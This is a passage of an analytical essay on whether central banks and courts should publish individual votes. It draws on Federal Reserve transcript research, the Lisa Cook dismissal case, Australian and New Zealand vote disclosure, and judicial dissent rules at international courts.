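The events of 1993 were close to an experiment because the members had not chosen the change, most had not expected it, and the archive preserved what they said before and after. Hansen and colleagues compared the four years on each side, focusing on the 19 people who were on the Committee when the news broke.

They treated two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members presented views they had prepared over several weeks. In the policy discussion that followed, Greenspan proposed a decision and the others responded. Discipline should show up mainly in the economic discussion, where preparation matters most, and conformity mainly in the policy discussion, where members can agree with Greenspan's proposal.

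To measure what members talked about, the researchers used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics, without being given a list of topics. It treats each statement as a mixture of these topics. If a statement is 70% about inflation and 30% about trade, and "price" makes up 5% of the words in inflation talk and 1% in trade talk, the chance that any given word in the statement is "price" is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 3.8%. The program works backwards from the words to estimate the mixtures. The researchers set the number of topics at 40, and most were easy to recognize.

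They also needed a measure of disagreement, and formal votes were little use because members of Greenspan's Committee usually voted together. Ellen Meade, an economist, had read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded 1,205 occasions on which a member accepted Greenspan's proposed rate or asked for a higher or lower one. Hansen and colleagues identified the topics that best predicted these disagreements, then used the topics a member discussed to estimate how likely she was to voice agreement with the chair.

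Simply comparing the Committee before and after 1993 is risky because the economy had also changed, and central bankers' taste for technical argument may have changed too. The Fed had also begun to edit its transcripts lightly, which might have removed short interjections. So the researchers compared members who had little experience in the Federal Reserve system with long-serving colleagues at the same meetings. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, but not career concerns, which should affect newcomers more.

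The table gives the main results as percentages of the average before the change. The newcomer column shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years of experience. The last column repeats that comparison around a false date, October 1990, when nothing relevant happened. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them.

| Measure | All members, before and after 1993 | Newcomers relative to veterans | Same comparison, false date |
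|---|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: numbers quoted | +53% | +48% | +48% (n.s.) |
| Economic discussion: time on data topics | −1% (n.s.) | +24% | −18% (n.s.) |
| Policy discussion: statements made | −16% | −34% | −19% (n.s.) |
| Policy discussion: questions asked | −29% | −52% | −24% (n.s.) |
| Policy discussion: numbers quoted | +45% | +78% | −27% (n.s.) |
| Policy discussion: estimated chance of agreeing with the chair | −1% (n.s.) | +3.5% | −0.1% (n.s.) |

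Newcomers brought more figures to the economic discussion and covered a wider range of subjects than their colleagues, which suggests that they had prepared more. But in the policy discussion that followed, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions, kept to fewer subjects and agreed with Greenspan more.

One sign of better preparation, the number of figures quoted in the economic discussion, rose by almost the same amount around the false date as around the real one. Hansen and colleagues regard the rise around the false date as noise, but it makes the rise around the real date less convincing. The other two signs are more convincing because both moved in the opposite direction around the false date.

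The evidence on dissent is also fragile. With 70 topics instead of 40, which fits the transcripts better, the rise in newcomers' agreement with the chair is about the same size but no longer statistically significant. It also isn't significant when the researchers use Meade's notes instead of their own estimates. The fall in questions is easier to believe, and it may be the greater loss, because a colleague's question can expose a mistake before the vote.

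### Did better preparation outweigh the silence?

Preparation should make a member's contributions more informative, while conformity should make them less so. Hansen and colleagues tried to find the net effect by measuring influence. They adapted PageRank, a method of ranking web pages by the links they receive, with more weight given to links from important pages. In their version, a member scores higher if colleagues later take up her topics, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves.

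After 1993 newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. The gain was 1.8% to 6.7% within a meeting, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between speakers, and 0.8% to 5.5% from one meeting to the next. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan grew by 1.6% to 12.4%, which matters because he nearly always got the policy he wanted. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, but they do not claim that interest rates were better as a result.

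The conclusion is plausible, but it relies on a measure that can count conformity as influence. The Committee often discusses the same subjects for several meetings in a row, so a newcomer who merely copies her colleagues' subjects in March will also sound like them in May, and the measure will count this as her influence on them. Conformity could produce some of the gain that Hansen and colleagues attribute to discipline.

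That objection is weaker within a single meeting, where the measure compares a newcomer's remarks on the economy with what others say later about policy. Newcomers' remarks on the economy had become less like their colleagues', so copying is a poor explanation for their greater influence. But the gain in influence on Greenspan within a meeting is statistically significant on only one of the three measures of similarity, and only weakly.

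Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had already used the 1993 change to study whether publication makes members reluctant to disagree. They modelled the choice between speaking up in public and in private, and tested the model on the Committee's deliberations. According to Hansen and colleagues' summary, members became less inclined to dissent from the chair once they knew outsiders would read their words.

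The two studies agree less than they first appear to. Meade and Stasavage compared the Committee before and after the change, so their result may partly reflect other things that happened around 1993. Hansen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their own measure and found no significant change in agreement across the whole Committee, only among newcomers relative to veterans. We can be fairly confident that publication made the discussion more scripted, but less confident that it suppressed disagreement in general.

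Both studies also show that named votes can reveal little about what members think. Under Greenspan, the votes suggested that the Committee mostly agreed with him, but Meade found far more disagreement in the discussions. The University of Texas's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) likewise describes persistent differences behind the Committee's united front, which it attributes to the chair's unusual power.

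Neither study provides much evidence about coercion. The transcript looks the same whether a member keeps quiet because someone has threatened her or because she wants to look competent. Votes were already on record by name before 1993, and the change was to publish the discussion, so the studies can't show how the same people would have voted in secret.

Private pressure would also be missing from a transcript. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that in the week before a meeting the chair would visit each governor and explain which way he was leaning. That is ordinary persuasion, but someone could make a threat in the same office. By the 1990s no president had removed a Fed official, so members then had much less reason to fear for their jobs than some of their successors.

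### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve Act lets a president dismiss governors only "for cause", which does not include disagreement over interest rates. Donald Trump repeatedly attacked Powell for not lowering rates, as Zawya's *US Supreme Court says Fed is unique* reported in May 2025. That August he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor whom Joe Biden had nominated. He cited unproven allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed.

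Cook denies the allegations and calls them a pretext. Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) quotes her as saying that Trump wanted her out "because I refused to bow to political pressure" over interest rates. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that she could stay while her lawsuit continued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump had not given her the chance the law required to dispute the charges. Without that chance, he reasoned, her protection would become "little more than at-will employment". The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true. Trump promised "appropriate action" against her.

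The Court held the same day that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies without giving a reason, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). That ruling also bears on the commissioners who license nuclear reactors. The Fed is the exception, and Cook kept her job by a single vote.

Trump had also threatened to dismiss Powell if he did not leave the Board when his term as chair ended, but Powell stayed on as a governor. Separately, the Justice Department investigated Powell's testimony about the $2.5 billion renovation of the Fed's headquarters, as National Mortgage News' *Federal Open Market Committee meeting* noted.

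No court has found that Cook was dismissed because of her votes. If she is right that she was, the case shows how officials can be coerced even where the law forbids punishing a vote. A president can use the voting record to choose whom to dismiss, then cite other grounds, such as an old mortgage application. A ban on dismissal over policy then protects officials only as far as courts are willing to examine those other grounds.

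Secret votes would probably not have protected her much. A president who wants a different majority needs vacancies, and he does not need to know how governors voted to seek vacancies among those he did not appoint. Governors also explain their views in speeches. Secrecy is more useful to members like the ECB's national governors, whose jobs are safe for now but who may hope for a second term.

A named vote also helps an official who wants to show loyalty. In April Miran, an economist from Trump's administration, was the only voter who asked for the lower rates that Trump wanted. He may have been sincere, but if he only wanted to please Trump, the published statement would still have proved how he voted.

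There is little sign that the threats got Trump the policy he wanted. In April, with her case still undecided, Cook voted with the majority to leave rates unchanged. The three members who openly wanted a tougher policy that month were all regional heads, whom the president does not appoint, and all three dissented in July in favour of a rise. Governors who privately agreed with them may have been afraid to say so, or the regional heads may have been more worried about inflation than the governors were. The votes don't show which explanation is right.

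### Warsh's dissenters and his new calendar

Trump had looked for a successor to Powell who would lower rates, but Warsh showed no inclination to do so at his first meeting, in June 2026. The business newspaper Mint reported that he won a unanimous vote by putting forward a statement of 132 words, down from more than 300 in April. A shorter statement can reduce dissent without changing anyone's mind, because members cannot vote against a sentence that the chair has left out. Three of the four dissenters in April had objected only to a passage in the statement.

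The agreement lasted one meeting. Burns (2026), in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*, compared the three dissents in July with those faced by earlier chairs. Paul Volcker faced two at his first meeting in 1979 and four at his second, but no chair since the 1970s had met so much opposition so early. Powell faced no dissents until his 11th meeting. The publication of their names did not stop the three members from dissenting in July, whatever pressure they felt.

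On 28 October Warsh announced that the Committee would vote less often. It will still meet eight times in 2027, but one meeting will deal only with long-term strategy, with no vote on rates and no policy statement. He expects two such meetings in 2028. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Fed sẽ không bỏ phiếu về lãi suất*, a Vietnamese news report, the Fed confirmed on 12 November that the 2027 strategy meeting will be on 26 and 27 October. The public will therefore get seven sets of named votes in 2027 and probably six in 2028.

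Warsh presents the calendar as a way to improve the Committee's thinking. In Mint's *US Fed Chair Kevin Warsh to bring major change*, he calls it "an institutional choice" that affects the quality of deliberation and ultimately its decisions. Members at a strategy meeting will have no proposal from the chair to accept or reject, which might make it easier for them to raise awkward questions.

The Fed has not decided whether outsiders will ever read those discussions. When reporters asked what it would disclose, Warsh replied that it was "not obvious", according to The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go*. The Fed currently publishes minutes of generally every regularly scheduled meeting, and its transcripts include discussions that do not lead to a vote. If that practice continues, transcripts of the first strategy meeting should appear in late 2032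 or soon after. But the Fed has not promised this, and its decision matters more than the number of votes, since members will speak differently if they expect nobody to write down what they say.

In 2014 Warsh reviewed the Bank of England's disclosure rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wants the Fed to Stop Explaining Everything*, he wanted the Bank to give its reasons immediately and release transcripts after a delay, but to hold eight meetings a year instead of 12. A chapter on committees that he published in 2016 cites a study of the Fed, *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*.

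The Bank's rate-setters had come to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. After the review, the Bank committed in August 2015 to publish transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve of the split. Members prepare their second-day speeches in advance, so publication can improve them without doing much harm, whereas publishing the first day could make the debate sterile.

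A strategy meeting without a transcript would extend that idea to the Fed, but nobody could later check who had seen a problem coming. The Bank's rule at least leaves a signed explanation from each member on the second day, while a meeting with no vote and no statement might leave nothing comparable. The rule was designed to encourage candour, and it gives little protection against coercion, because a government can punish members for their published positions without knowing how they reached them.

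### What a five-year delay protects

The Fed's delay in releasing transcripts keeps how a member reached her vote private for five years. If she argued for a rate rise and then voted with the majority to hold, the White House learns of her vote the same afternoon and of her argument five years later. The delay gives her some protection, and the ECB withholds the same kind of information when it refuses to say which governors were ready to raise rates.

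Many members, however, are still in office when the transcripts come out five years later. A governor's full term is 14 years, so anything she says in the first nine can become public while she is still on the Board, although most governors take over part of someone else's term and serve for less time. The heads of the regional banks serve five-year terms. If one of them wants a second term, the transcripts of her earliest meetings will come out at about the time her directors and the governors decide whether to reappoint her.

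The person who might punish an official for her remarks may also still be in power when the transcripts come out, or may have returned to it. The transcripts from Trump's first presidency, which ran from January 2017 to January 2021, were all due for release by early 2026, one year into his second. The Fed would have needed a delay of 12 years, longer than the Bank of England's eight, to keep a remark made in his first month from him until he leaves office in January 2029.

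A longer delay would help only if later officials respected it. The FOMC members of the 1970s and 1980s had no reason to negotiate a delay, since they thought no transcripts existed. Many had probably left by the time Congress asked about the archive, and their successors decided to publish the transcripts.

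## Australia and New Zealand: publishing the count without the names

The public learns more from an unattributed count than from the ECB's anonymous accounts, which omit how many members held a view, but less than from the Fed's same-day list of names. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) began publishing such counts in July 2025. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had published them since 2019, but switched to publishing names in April 2026.

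The central banks of Australia and New Zealand each set interest rates for one country, so they don't have the ECB's problem of different governments pressing their own appointees for different policies. Their policymakers can still face domestic lobbying or become timid in debate.

### Australia's new board

In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) recommended publishing vote counts without members' names. According to The Adviser, a magazine for mortgage brokers, the reviewers thought a count would show where the debate lay and how close the decision was. They also thought a close vote to change rates would hint that the bank was nearing the end of a run of changes. They opposed naming members in votes or minutes because names might stifle frank discussion and expose members to lobbying.

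The nine members of the new Monetary Policy Board are the RBA's governor, Michele Bullock; her deputy, Andrew Hauser; the head of the Treasury, Jenny Wilkinson; and six part-time outsiders.

The Reserve Bank of Australia first published a vote count in July 2025, in its *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board*. The board had voted 6 to 3 to leave its rate at 3.85%, when most forecasters expected a cut. Governor Michele Bullock told reporters that the members disagreed about timing, not direction. She refused to say how she had voted, according to বং-সময় সংবাদ's *জরুরী সতর্কতা আরবিএ বস সুদের হারের সিদ্ধান্তের পরে অস্ট্রেলিয়াকে হতবাক করার পরে*, a Bengali news report. The minutes came out two weeks later and gave the majority's reasons without names. investingLive's *RBA July minutes* (2025) reports that the majority found some inflation data slightly firmer than expected and thought a third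 cut in four meetings would hardly be "cautious and gradual".

In 2026 the board raised rates five times. It split 5 to 4 in March and 8 to 1 in May, and on 3 November it voted 6 to 3 for a rate of 4.85%, the highest since 2008. Bullock again explained the dissent without naming the dissenters. She said the three had put more emphasis on the risks to the economy, according to The Straits Times' *Australian central bank chief signals pause after split decision* (2026).

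A vote count shows how many members disagreed, but not how far apart they were. In March, all nine members agreed that a rise was needed and differed mainly on when, as ActionForex's *RBA Hikes Cash Rate to 4.1% in Split Decision* (2026) noted at the time. By the reviewers' logic, the 5 to 4 vote for a rise should have meant that the rises were nearly over, but by November the rate was another 0.75 points higher.

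Much of the criticism in Australia concerned the board's part-time majority. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor, warned in 2023 that giving outsiders two-thirds of the votes would undermine the governor's authority. The chief economist of AMP, a financial company, feared that the governor would end up defending decisions she had opposed. Hiding the names eases this problem, since the public can't tell when the governor has lost a vote, but it also lets people suspect she has lost whenever the board divides.

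### New Zealand names its voters

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Committee Charter* (2019) required the committee to seek consensus, to vote if it could not reach one, and to publish "an unattributed record of any vote taken". Members could give their own views in public after consulting the committee, but could not describe their colleagues' views. The committee voted 5 to 1 under this rule in November 2025 (O'Leary, *RBNZ Lowers OCR 25bp To 2.25%*), and the Bank did not name the dissenter.

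Anna Breman became governor the following month. She came from Sweden's central bank, which publishes individual votes. On 30 April 2026 the committee and the finance minister, Nicola Willis, agreed a new charter under which the Bank publishes how each member voted whenever the committee holds a vote. The committee also intends to name members who hold materially different views, even when it decides by consensus. Members, who were "welcome" to share their views publicly under the old charter, are now "encouraged" to do so, according to Central Banking's *RBNZ rate setters ‘encouraged’ to share views under new charter*.

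Breman gave her reasons in the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Enhanced Monetary Policy Committee transparency changes announced* (2026). She argued that transparency keeps central banks accountable to the public and makes their decisions credible. She added that the charter would make it easier for members to explain their individual views and would bring New Zealand into line with some of the world's most transparent central banks. The announcement does not discuss the lobbying that worried Australia's reviewers.

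In Newstalk ZB's *'Baby step'* (2026), Michael Reddell, a former senior economist at the Bank, welcomed the change but thought it small, because the committee nearly always reached a consensus. At the next meeting, on 27 May, three members voted to keep the rate at 2.25% and three voted for a quarter-point rise, and Breman used her casting vote to keep it. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *OCR held at 2.25%* (2026) names both groups and gives their reasons. Breman, the assistant governor Karen Silk and the chief economist Paul Conway thought a weak economy would restrain inflation. The three external members, Carl Hansen, Hayley Gourley and Prasanna Gai, feared that firms would pass on higher costs from the war in the Middle East, and that waiting might mean larger rises later.

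Analysts used the names the same day. *A Hawkish Hold* (2026), from the commercial bank BNZ, pointed out that the people about to give a dozen interviews for the central bank had all voted against a rise, so the interviews might sound softer than the record of the meeting. Hansen and Gourley then gave their own interviews. Hansen said he would have raised the rate in May and probably paused in July. He also supported the new openness, and Silk told reporters that everyone on the committee was comfortable with public votes, according to interest.co.nz. But members who had just agreed to the charter were unlikely to complain about it.

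In July the committee raised the rate by consensus, but the Bank still published individual members' views. Gai and Gourley believed inflation was more likely to turn out too high than too low, while the other four thought the risks were balanced, according to ActionForex's *RBNZ Raises OCR, Consensus Masks Diverging Inflation Views*. This partly answers Reddell's objection, since the public can learn what individual members think even when they don't vote.

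The committee split again on 28 October, ten days before a general election. It voted 4 to 3 to leave the rate at 2.75%, although 22 of 27 economists in a Reuters poll had expected a rise. *Reserve Bank's surprise OCR hold* (Oliver, 2026) lists the votes. Hansen and Gai switched sides to join Breman in voting to hold, and Rebecca Williams, a newly appointed senior manager at the Bank, also voted to hold. Conway and Silk, who both work under Breman, joined Gourley in voting for a rise.

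Two senior employees were thus willing to oppose their governor by name, which is a little evidence against a strong conformity effect. Conway's silence is a small hint in the other direction. He usually has plenty to say about the Bank's decisions but said nothing about this one, according to interest.co.nz's *A penny for his thoughts* (2026). His silence could have many causes, and nobody knows how any of the seven would have voted in secret.

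It is too early to tell whether publishing names has changed how members behave. Few meetings have taken place under the new charter, and it coincided with a new governor, a busier calendar and an energy shock that would have divided many committees anyway. The committee will review the charter after 12 months and report to the finance minister. According to the Bank's announcement, the review will consider public understanding, the airing of individual views and the effect on monetary policy. The list does not include whether anyone has put pressure on members, though the finance minister is one of the people best placed to do so.

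### What a bare count gives away

If an outsider sees a vote count from a nine-member board and knows nothing that distinguishes the members, the chance that any particular member was in a minority of *m* is *m*/9. The outsider can also work out how many lists of names would fit the count.

| Count | Lists of names that fit | Chance that a given member was in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 1 | 0% |
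| 8–1 | 9 | 11% |
| 7–2 | 36 | 22% |
| 6–3 | 84 | 33% |
| 5–4 | 126 | 44% |

If nine members vote and only the count is published, a 9 to 0 result reveals how everyone voted. After an 8 to 1 vote, each member has a one-in-nine chance of being the dissenter as far as outsiders can tell, which protects a lone dissenter well. After a 6 to 3 vote, the chance that any given member dissented rises to one in three.

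Publishing only the count protects the majority much less. After Australia's 8 to 1 vote in May 2026, anyone who wanted to punish a member for raising rates could have picked any member at random and had an eight in nine chance of being right. Likewise, if eight of nine keyholders approve a technology, the count barely protects them from people who wanted refusal, though it does protect the one who refused from people who wanted approval.

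The rules for breaking ties can also reveal a vote. If New Zealand had published only the 3 to 3 count in May, everyone would still have known that Breman favoured leaving the rate alone, because her casting vote decided the result. (Some cryptographic schemes hide even the count and reveal only whether enough members approved.)

### How outsiders narrow the field

In practice, some members are more likely to dissent than others. According to ActionForex's *RBA Split Decision, Opts to Wait Until August* (2025), Bullock and Hauser probably followed a staff recommendation to leave the rate unchanged in the 6 to 3 vote of July 2025, and some of the external members were probably not convinced. If Bullock and Hauser did vote with the majority, the three dissenters were among the other seven members, and the chance that any one of those seven dissented rises from 33% to 43%. If Wilkinson also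 voted with the majority, it rises to 50% for each of the six external members.

Speeches can reveal more about how members voted than job titles can. Suppose a nine-member board announces an 8 to 1 approval. Before the vote, outsiders had heard one sceptical member speak and put her chance of refusing at 50%. They put each of the other eight at 5%. Assume that the members decide independently. To estimate each member's chance of being the dissenter, outsiders convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and divide each member's odds by the total for all nine. The sceptic's odds are 1 and everyone else's are 1/19, so the chance that she was the dissenter is 1 ÷ (1 + 8/19), or about 70%. The chance for each of the others falls to less than 4%. Without the speeches, each of the nine would have had an 11% chance.

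If the published count is 8 to 1, one reliable leak of the dissenter's name reveals how all nine members voted. Members can also cast suspicion on their colleagues by disclosing their own votes. If two members of the majority in a 6 to 3 vote convince a lobbyist that they approved, the lobbyist knows that three of the remaining seven dissented. Each disclosure increases the suspicion on the others and gives them more reason to speak. If all six members of the majority do so, the three dissenters are exposed even if they stay silent.

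Bullock's refusal to discuss her vote helps prevent this, as long as she refuses every time. If she answered whenever she had voted with the majority, her first refusal would reveal that she had dissented.

A bare count also lets members lie about how they voted. After a 6 to 3 approval, a keyholder who approved can tell a government that had threatened her that she was one of the three who refused. Neither she nor the government has a record that could settle the matter. All nine members could make the same claim to different people without contradicting the count. If more than three made it to the same person, the count would show that someone was lying, but not who. After a 9 to 0 vote, nobody can credibly claim to have refused. The lie therefore protects a frightened member only if at least one colleague did refuse, and only while outsiders don't know the names of everyone who did.

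Because the count is published without names, she can lie about her vote to avoid blame as well as to protect herself from the government. If the decision ends in disaster, she can claim to have opposed it, and the three who did oppose it can't prove they did.

### Judging the board and judging its members

When the remedy applies to the whole board, a parliament needs only the vote count and the arguments on each side, without names. If a nine-member board repeatedly splits 5 to 4, parliament can ask the chair why, and if the decisions turn out badly, it can change the board's instructions or composition.

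The published count isn't enough for deciding whom to reappoint. Suppose a board makes ten decisions by 6 to 3 and the majority proves wrong every time. The members have cast 30 correct votes, but the counts don't show who cast them. The same three people may have cast all 30, in which case the appointers should keep them and replace the other six. Or the minority may have changed from one decision to the next, so that each member was right three or four times and none stands out.

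New Zealand's published names have already begun to show such differences between members. Gourley wanted a rise in both May and October, while Hansen and Gai wanted one in May but not in October. The counts alone, 3 to 3 and 4 to 3, would not have shown that anyone had changed sides. Two votes are too few to judge anyone, but a few years of votes, compared with what happened to inflation, would give appointers some evidence for judging members.

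A compromise that published the count but showed the names only to the appointers would reveal members' votes to the people with the most power over their careers while hiding them from the public. Australia may be closer to that arrangement than its rules suggest, because Wilkinson, who runs a government department, sits on the board and takes part in its debates. There is no evidence that she has told ministers how her colleagues voted. If she or anyone else did, Australia would have a leaky secret ballot, the worst arrangement according to Dal Bó's argument. New Zealand's Treasury also had an observer at the May meeting, but the public learned the names too.

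## Courts that keep their deliberations secret

Judges, like central bankers, make their decisions in private. Some courts then name every judge who disagreed, while others don't reveal whether anyone did. This choice matters most on international courts, where governments select the judges and later appear before them as parties.

### Secret discussion and secret votes

Judges who deliberate in private can try out an argument and later drop it without looking inconsistent. Privacy also makes it harder for a government that is losing a case to pressure an undecided judge. Both benefits come from keeping the discussion secret, so a court can preserve them and still publish the votes at the end.

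Hiding the votes as well serves to protect the court's authority. Naurin, a political scientist, argues that this authority depends on losers accepting that the law required the result, which is harder when they know that four of nine judges disagreed. He and Øyvind Stiansen studied the European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights, both of which publish dissents. They found that governments were significantly less likely to comply with a judgment when a judge had publicly dissented. The most contentious cases probably attract both dissent and noncompliance, so the dissents may not explain the whole difference.

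Naurin sees benefits in dissent too, because a majority that expects a public challenge has to argue more carefully. A dissent can also influence later legislation. The US Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter had sued too late over years of unequal pay. By his account, Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent was so forceful that Congress changed the law in only two years.

The legal texts that require secrecy are seldom clear about whether it covers the votes. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, requires deliberations to take place in private and remain secret. The European Court of Human Rights has almost the same rule. Both courts nevertheless publish the vote count and the names, because their judges read "deliberations" to mean only the discussion. The EU's Court of Justice reads similar words to cover everything, including the number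 of judges who disagreed.

### Four courts, four rules

| Court | Term of office | What outsiders learn about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Nothing |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | 12 years, not renewable | Signed dissents, if the dissenters wish, and sometimes the count |
| WTO Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | Unsigned separate opinions |
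| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | The count and signed separate opinions |

The EU court's rules date from the negotiations that founded its predecessor in 1951. France proposed six-year renewable terms. The Belgian delegate objected that these would leave judges at the mercy of ministers, and the Dutch asked for published dissents, but neither succeeded. As a sort of compensation, France proposed the office of Advocate General, whose holder gives a public opinion on a case before the judges decide it. The public therefore gets a second, signed view of many cases, but from someone who has no vote.

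The court's secrecy is unusually thorough. Its Grand Chamber has 15 judges and decides by majority, so up to seven may disagree with a judgment that looks unanimous. A government that loses a case cannot tell whether the judge it nominated dissented.

Germany lets each dissenting judge decide whether to be named. A 1970 law allowed judges of the Constitutional Court to attach signed dissents to its decisions and limited them to a single term. A judge who fears the consequences of dissenting can choose not to publish a dissent, so the absence of her name doesn't prove that she agreed. Dissenters at the ICJ could once stay unnamed too. In 1960 it adopted an advisory opinion on a shipping organization's safety committee by nine votes to five, and only two of the five dissenters identified themselves. Since 1978 its rules have required it to name the judges in the majority.

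The World Trade Organization (WTO) set up its Appellate Body to hear appeals in trade disputes between governments. Three of its seven members heard each case. They could write separate opinions but not sign them, and they rarely disagreed in public. Hillman (2017), a former member, writes in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* that the body's members greatly valued consensus and that its 90-day deadline left little time for long dissents.

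The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, has always published signed opinions, but it has not always protected the judges who wrote them. Judges originally served nine-year terms and could seek another. A reform that took effect in 1998 cut the term to six years, still renewable, so judges needed their governments to renominate them sooner. In 1997 the Bulgarian judge had joined a unanimous judgment against Bulgaria, the first against any of the court's new eastern members, and the following year his government declined to nominate him again. The timing suggests a reprisal but doesn't prove one, since the reform required every judge to seek a new mandate then. Governments later agreed to a single nine-year term, which took effect in 2010.

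### The Judicial Trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack offered a general explanation of such choices in "The Judicial Trilemma" (2017). They argue that a court can maximize at most two of three values, which they define narrowly:

- Independence is a judge's freedom to decide on the facts and the law, without outside influences such as the wishes of powerful states.
- Accountability is a structural check on the individual judge, chiefly the need to win reappointment or re-election.
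- Transparency means that outsiders can identify each judge's position, usually from named votes or signed opinions.

A judge who needs her government's support for a second term is in the same position as the ECB's national governors, so publishing her vote puts her independence at risk. The court can protect her by keeping her vote secret, which reduces transparency, or the states can give her a single term, which makes her less accountable.

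The EU court gives up transparency, while the Strasbourg court and, by the same reasoning, the German court give up accountability. The ICJ combines named votes with renewable nine-year terms, which puts its judges' independence at risk. Dunoff and Pollack argue that this combination creates a systemic threat, but they don't claim that judges in this position are actually compromised.

Renewable terms give the EU court less accountability than the theory implies. Governments can refuse a judge another six-year term, but they must decide without knowing how she voted. They may therefore reappoint a judge who opposed them in every case, or decline to reappoint one who always took their side.

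Between 2012 and 2016, Dunoff and Pollack interviewed 13 serving judges, six former judges and court officials from the ICJ, the Appellate Body and the two European courts. Judges at the EU court linked secrecy to their short renewable terms, but also valued unanimous judgments for the sake of legitimacy and collegiality. All seven serving Strasbourg judges they interviewed supported the move to a single term. The sample was small, and Dunoff and Pollack did not present it as representative.

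Interviews are also a poor way to find out whether judges give in to pressure, since few would admit it. Hillman cites a 2007 meeting of 16 judges from 11 international courts, who believed that most international judges don't change their conduct to stay on the bench. But they thought the threat that re-election posed to independence, or at least to its appearance, was too great to ignore.

### The veto of Seung Wha Chang

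Appellate Body members served renewable terms and issued unsigned opinions, so the trilemma implies that they should have been fairly independent. In May 2016 the United States tested that independence by blocking a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean expert in trade law.

Hillman reports that American officials publicly linked the veto to four cases. Chang was one of the three members who heard each appeal, and each report named all three, so the officials did not need to know how he had voted. If none of the three wrote a dissent, readers could hold them all responsible for the result, just as a 9 to 0 count shows how all nine members voted. If one had written an unsigned dissent, readers who knew nothing of the members' earlier writings would have had a one-in-three chance of guessing its author.

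Governments could also get clues to each member's views from the questions that member asked at oral hearings, but these clues could mislead. A former member told Dunoff and Pollack that colleagues drafted questions together and divided them among themselves, so a hostile question did not always reflect the view of the judge who asked it.

The Financial Times' *US accused of undermining WTO* (2016) reported warnings from the EU and legal scholars that the veto threatened the court's impartiality. Criticism of Washington was universal at a meeting on 23 May, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. Slammed At DSB For Blocking Korean Appellate Body Reappointment*. But the governments that criticized the veto generally agreed that they should discuss how far the court's authority extended.

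That agreement points to the best case for the veto. The United States complained that the body decided questions nobody had raised and treated its past decisions almost as binding law. Hillman thinks some other governments shared these concerns, though not the American tactics. If a judge exceeds her powers, refusing her a second term is an ordinary form of accountability. But a government can make the same complaint about a judge who merely ruled against it, and here the complaining government also held the veto.

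Hillman had already lost the chance of a second term in 2011. According to press reports she cites, the office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) wanted an American member who would defend US interests more boldly, and thought she had not dissented enough in cases about trade remedies such as anti-dumping duties. She replies that only one of her cases directly challenged an American trade remedy, and that the United States won it. She is not a neutral witness, but her account illustrates a danger that secrecy can't remove. A government that demands dissents and sees none can punish a member without knowing who wrote which opinion.

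Before these disputes, the WTO had always reappointed members who wanted a second term, so Chang's case shows what one determined government could do rather than what most governments did. It is still strong evidence that unsigned opinions protect judges poorly on a panel of three. The EU court's practice might have protected him better, because it hides whether anyone dissented as well as who did. But even that practice would not have stopped a government willing to punish any judge who took part in a decision it disliked.

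The conflict then spread from one member to the whole Appellate Body. Three of its seven seats were due to be empty by the end of 2017. In February 2018, 36 WTO members, counting the EU as one, proposed a decision on filling the vacancies. In USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018), the United States declined to support it. In December 2019, the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear a new appeal. Two months later, USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Report on the WTO Appellate Body* (2020) set out the American complaints at length. A rule about signatures could not have protected the Appellate Body's members from a government that refused to replace them.

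### Who holds the power to reappoint

Hillman accepts most of the trilemma but thinks it treats accountability too simply. A judge whose second term depends on one government has a strong reason to please it. Hillman argues that accountability threatens a judge's independence less when many states have a roughly equal say, because their wishes conflict and no single government can demand the judge's loyalty.

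Her argument works if a majority decides, but the WTO gave every member a veto. Spreading power among many states protects a judge only if no single state can block her reappointment. Suppose 100 states must agree to reappoint her, and each has a 1% chance of objecting because it resents one of her judgments. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it took 51 objections to remove her, she would almost certainly keep her post.

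Costa Rica's constitutional court shows the benefit of a high bar for removal. The court regularly rules against the government, even though its judges serve renewable eight-year terms and publish their opinions, a combination that should weaken their independence under the trilemma. Judges automatically get a new term unless enough legislators vote to remove them, and no party has had enough votes to do that alone.

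The effect of a published vote therefore depends on who reads it and what that reader can do, as Gersbach and Hahn found for central bankers. Hillman also disputes that outsiders need judges' names. She would call a court transparent if it regularly published unsigned dissents, since readers can judge an argument without knowing its author. Unsigned dissents are enough for a lawyer studying the law, but anyone deciding whether to reappoint a judge needs to know how that judge voted.

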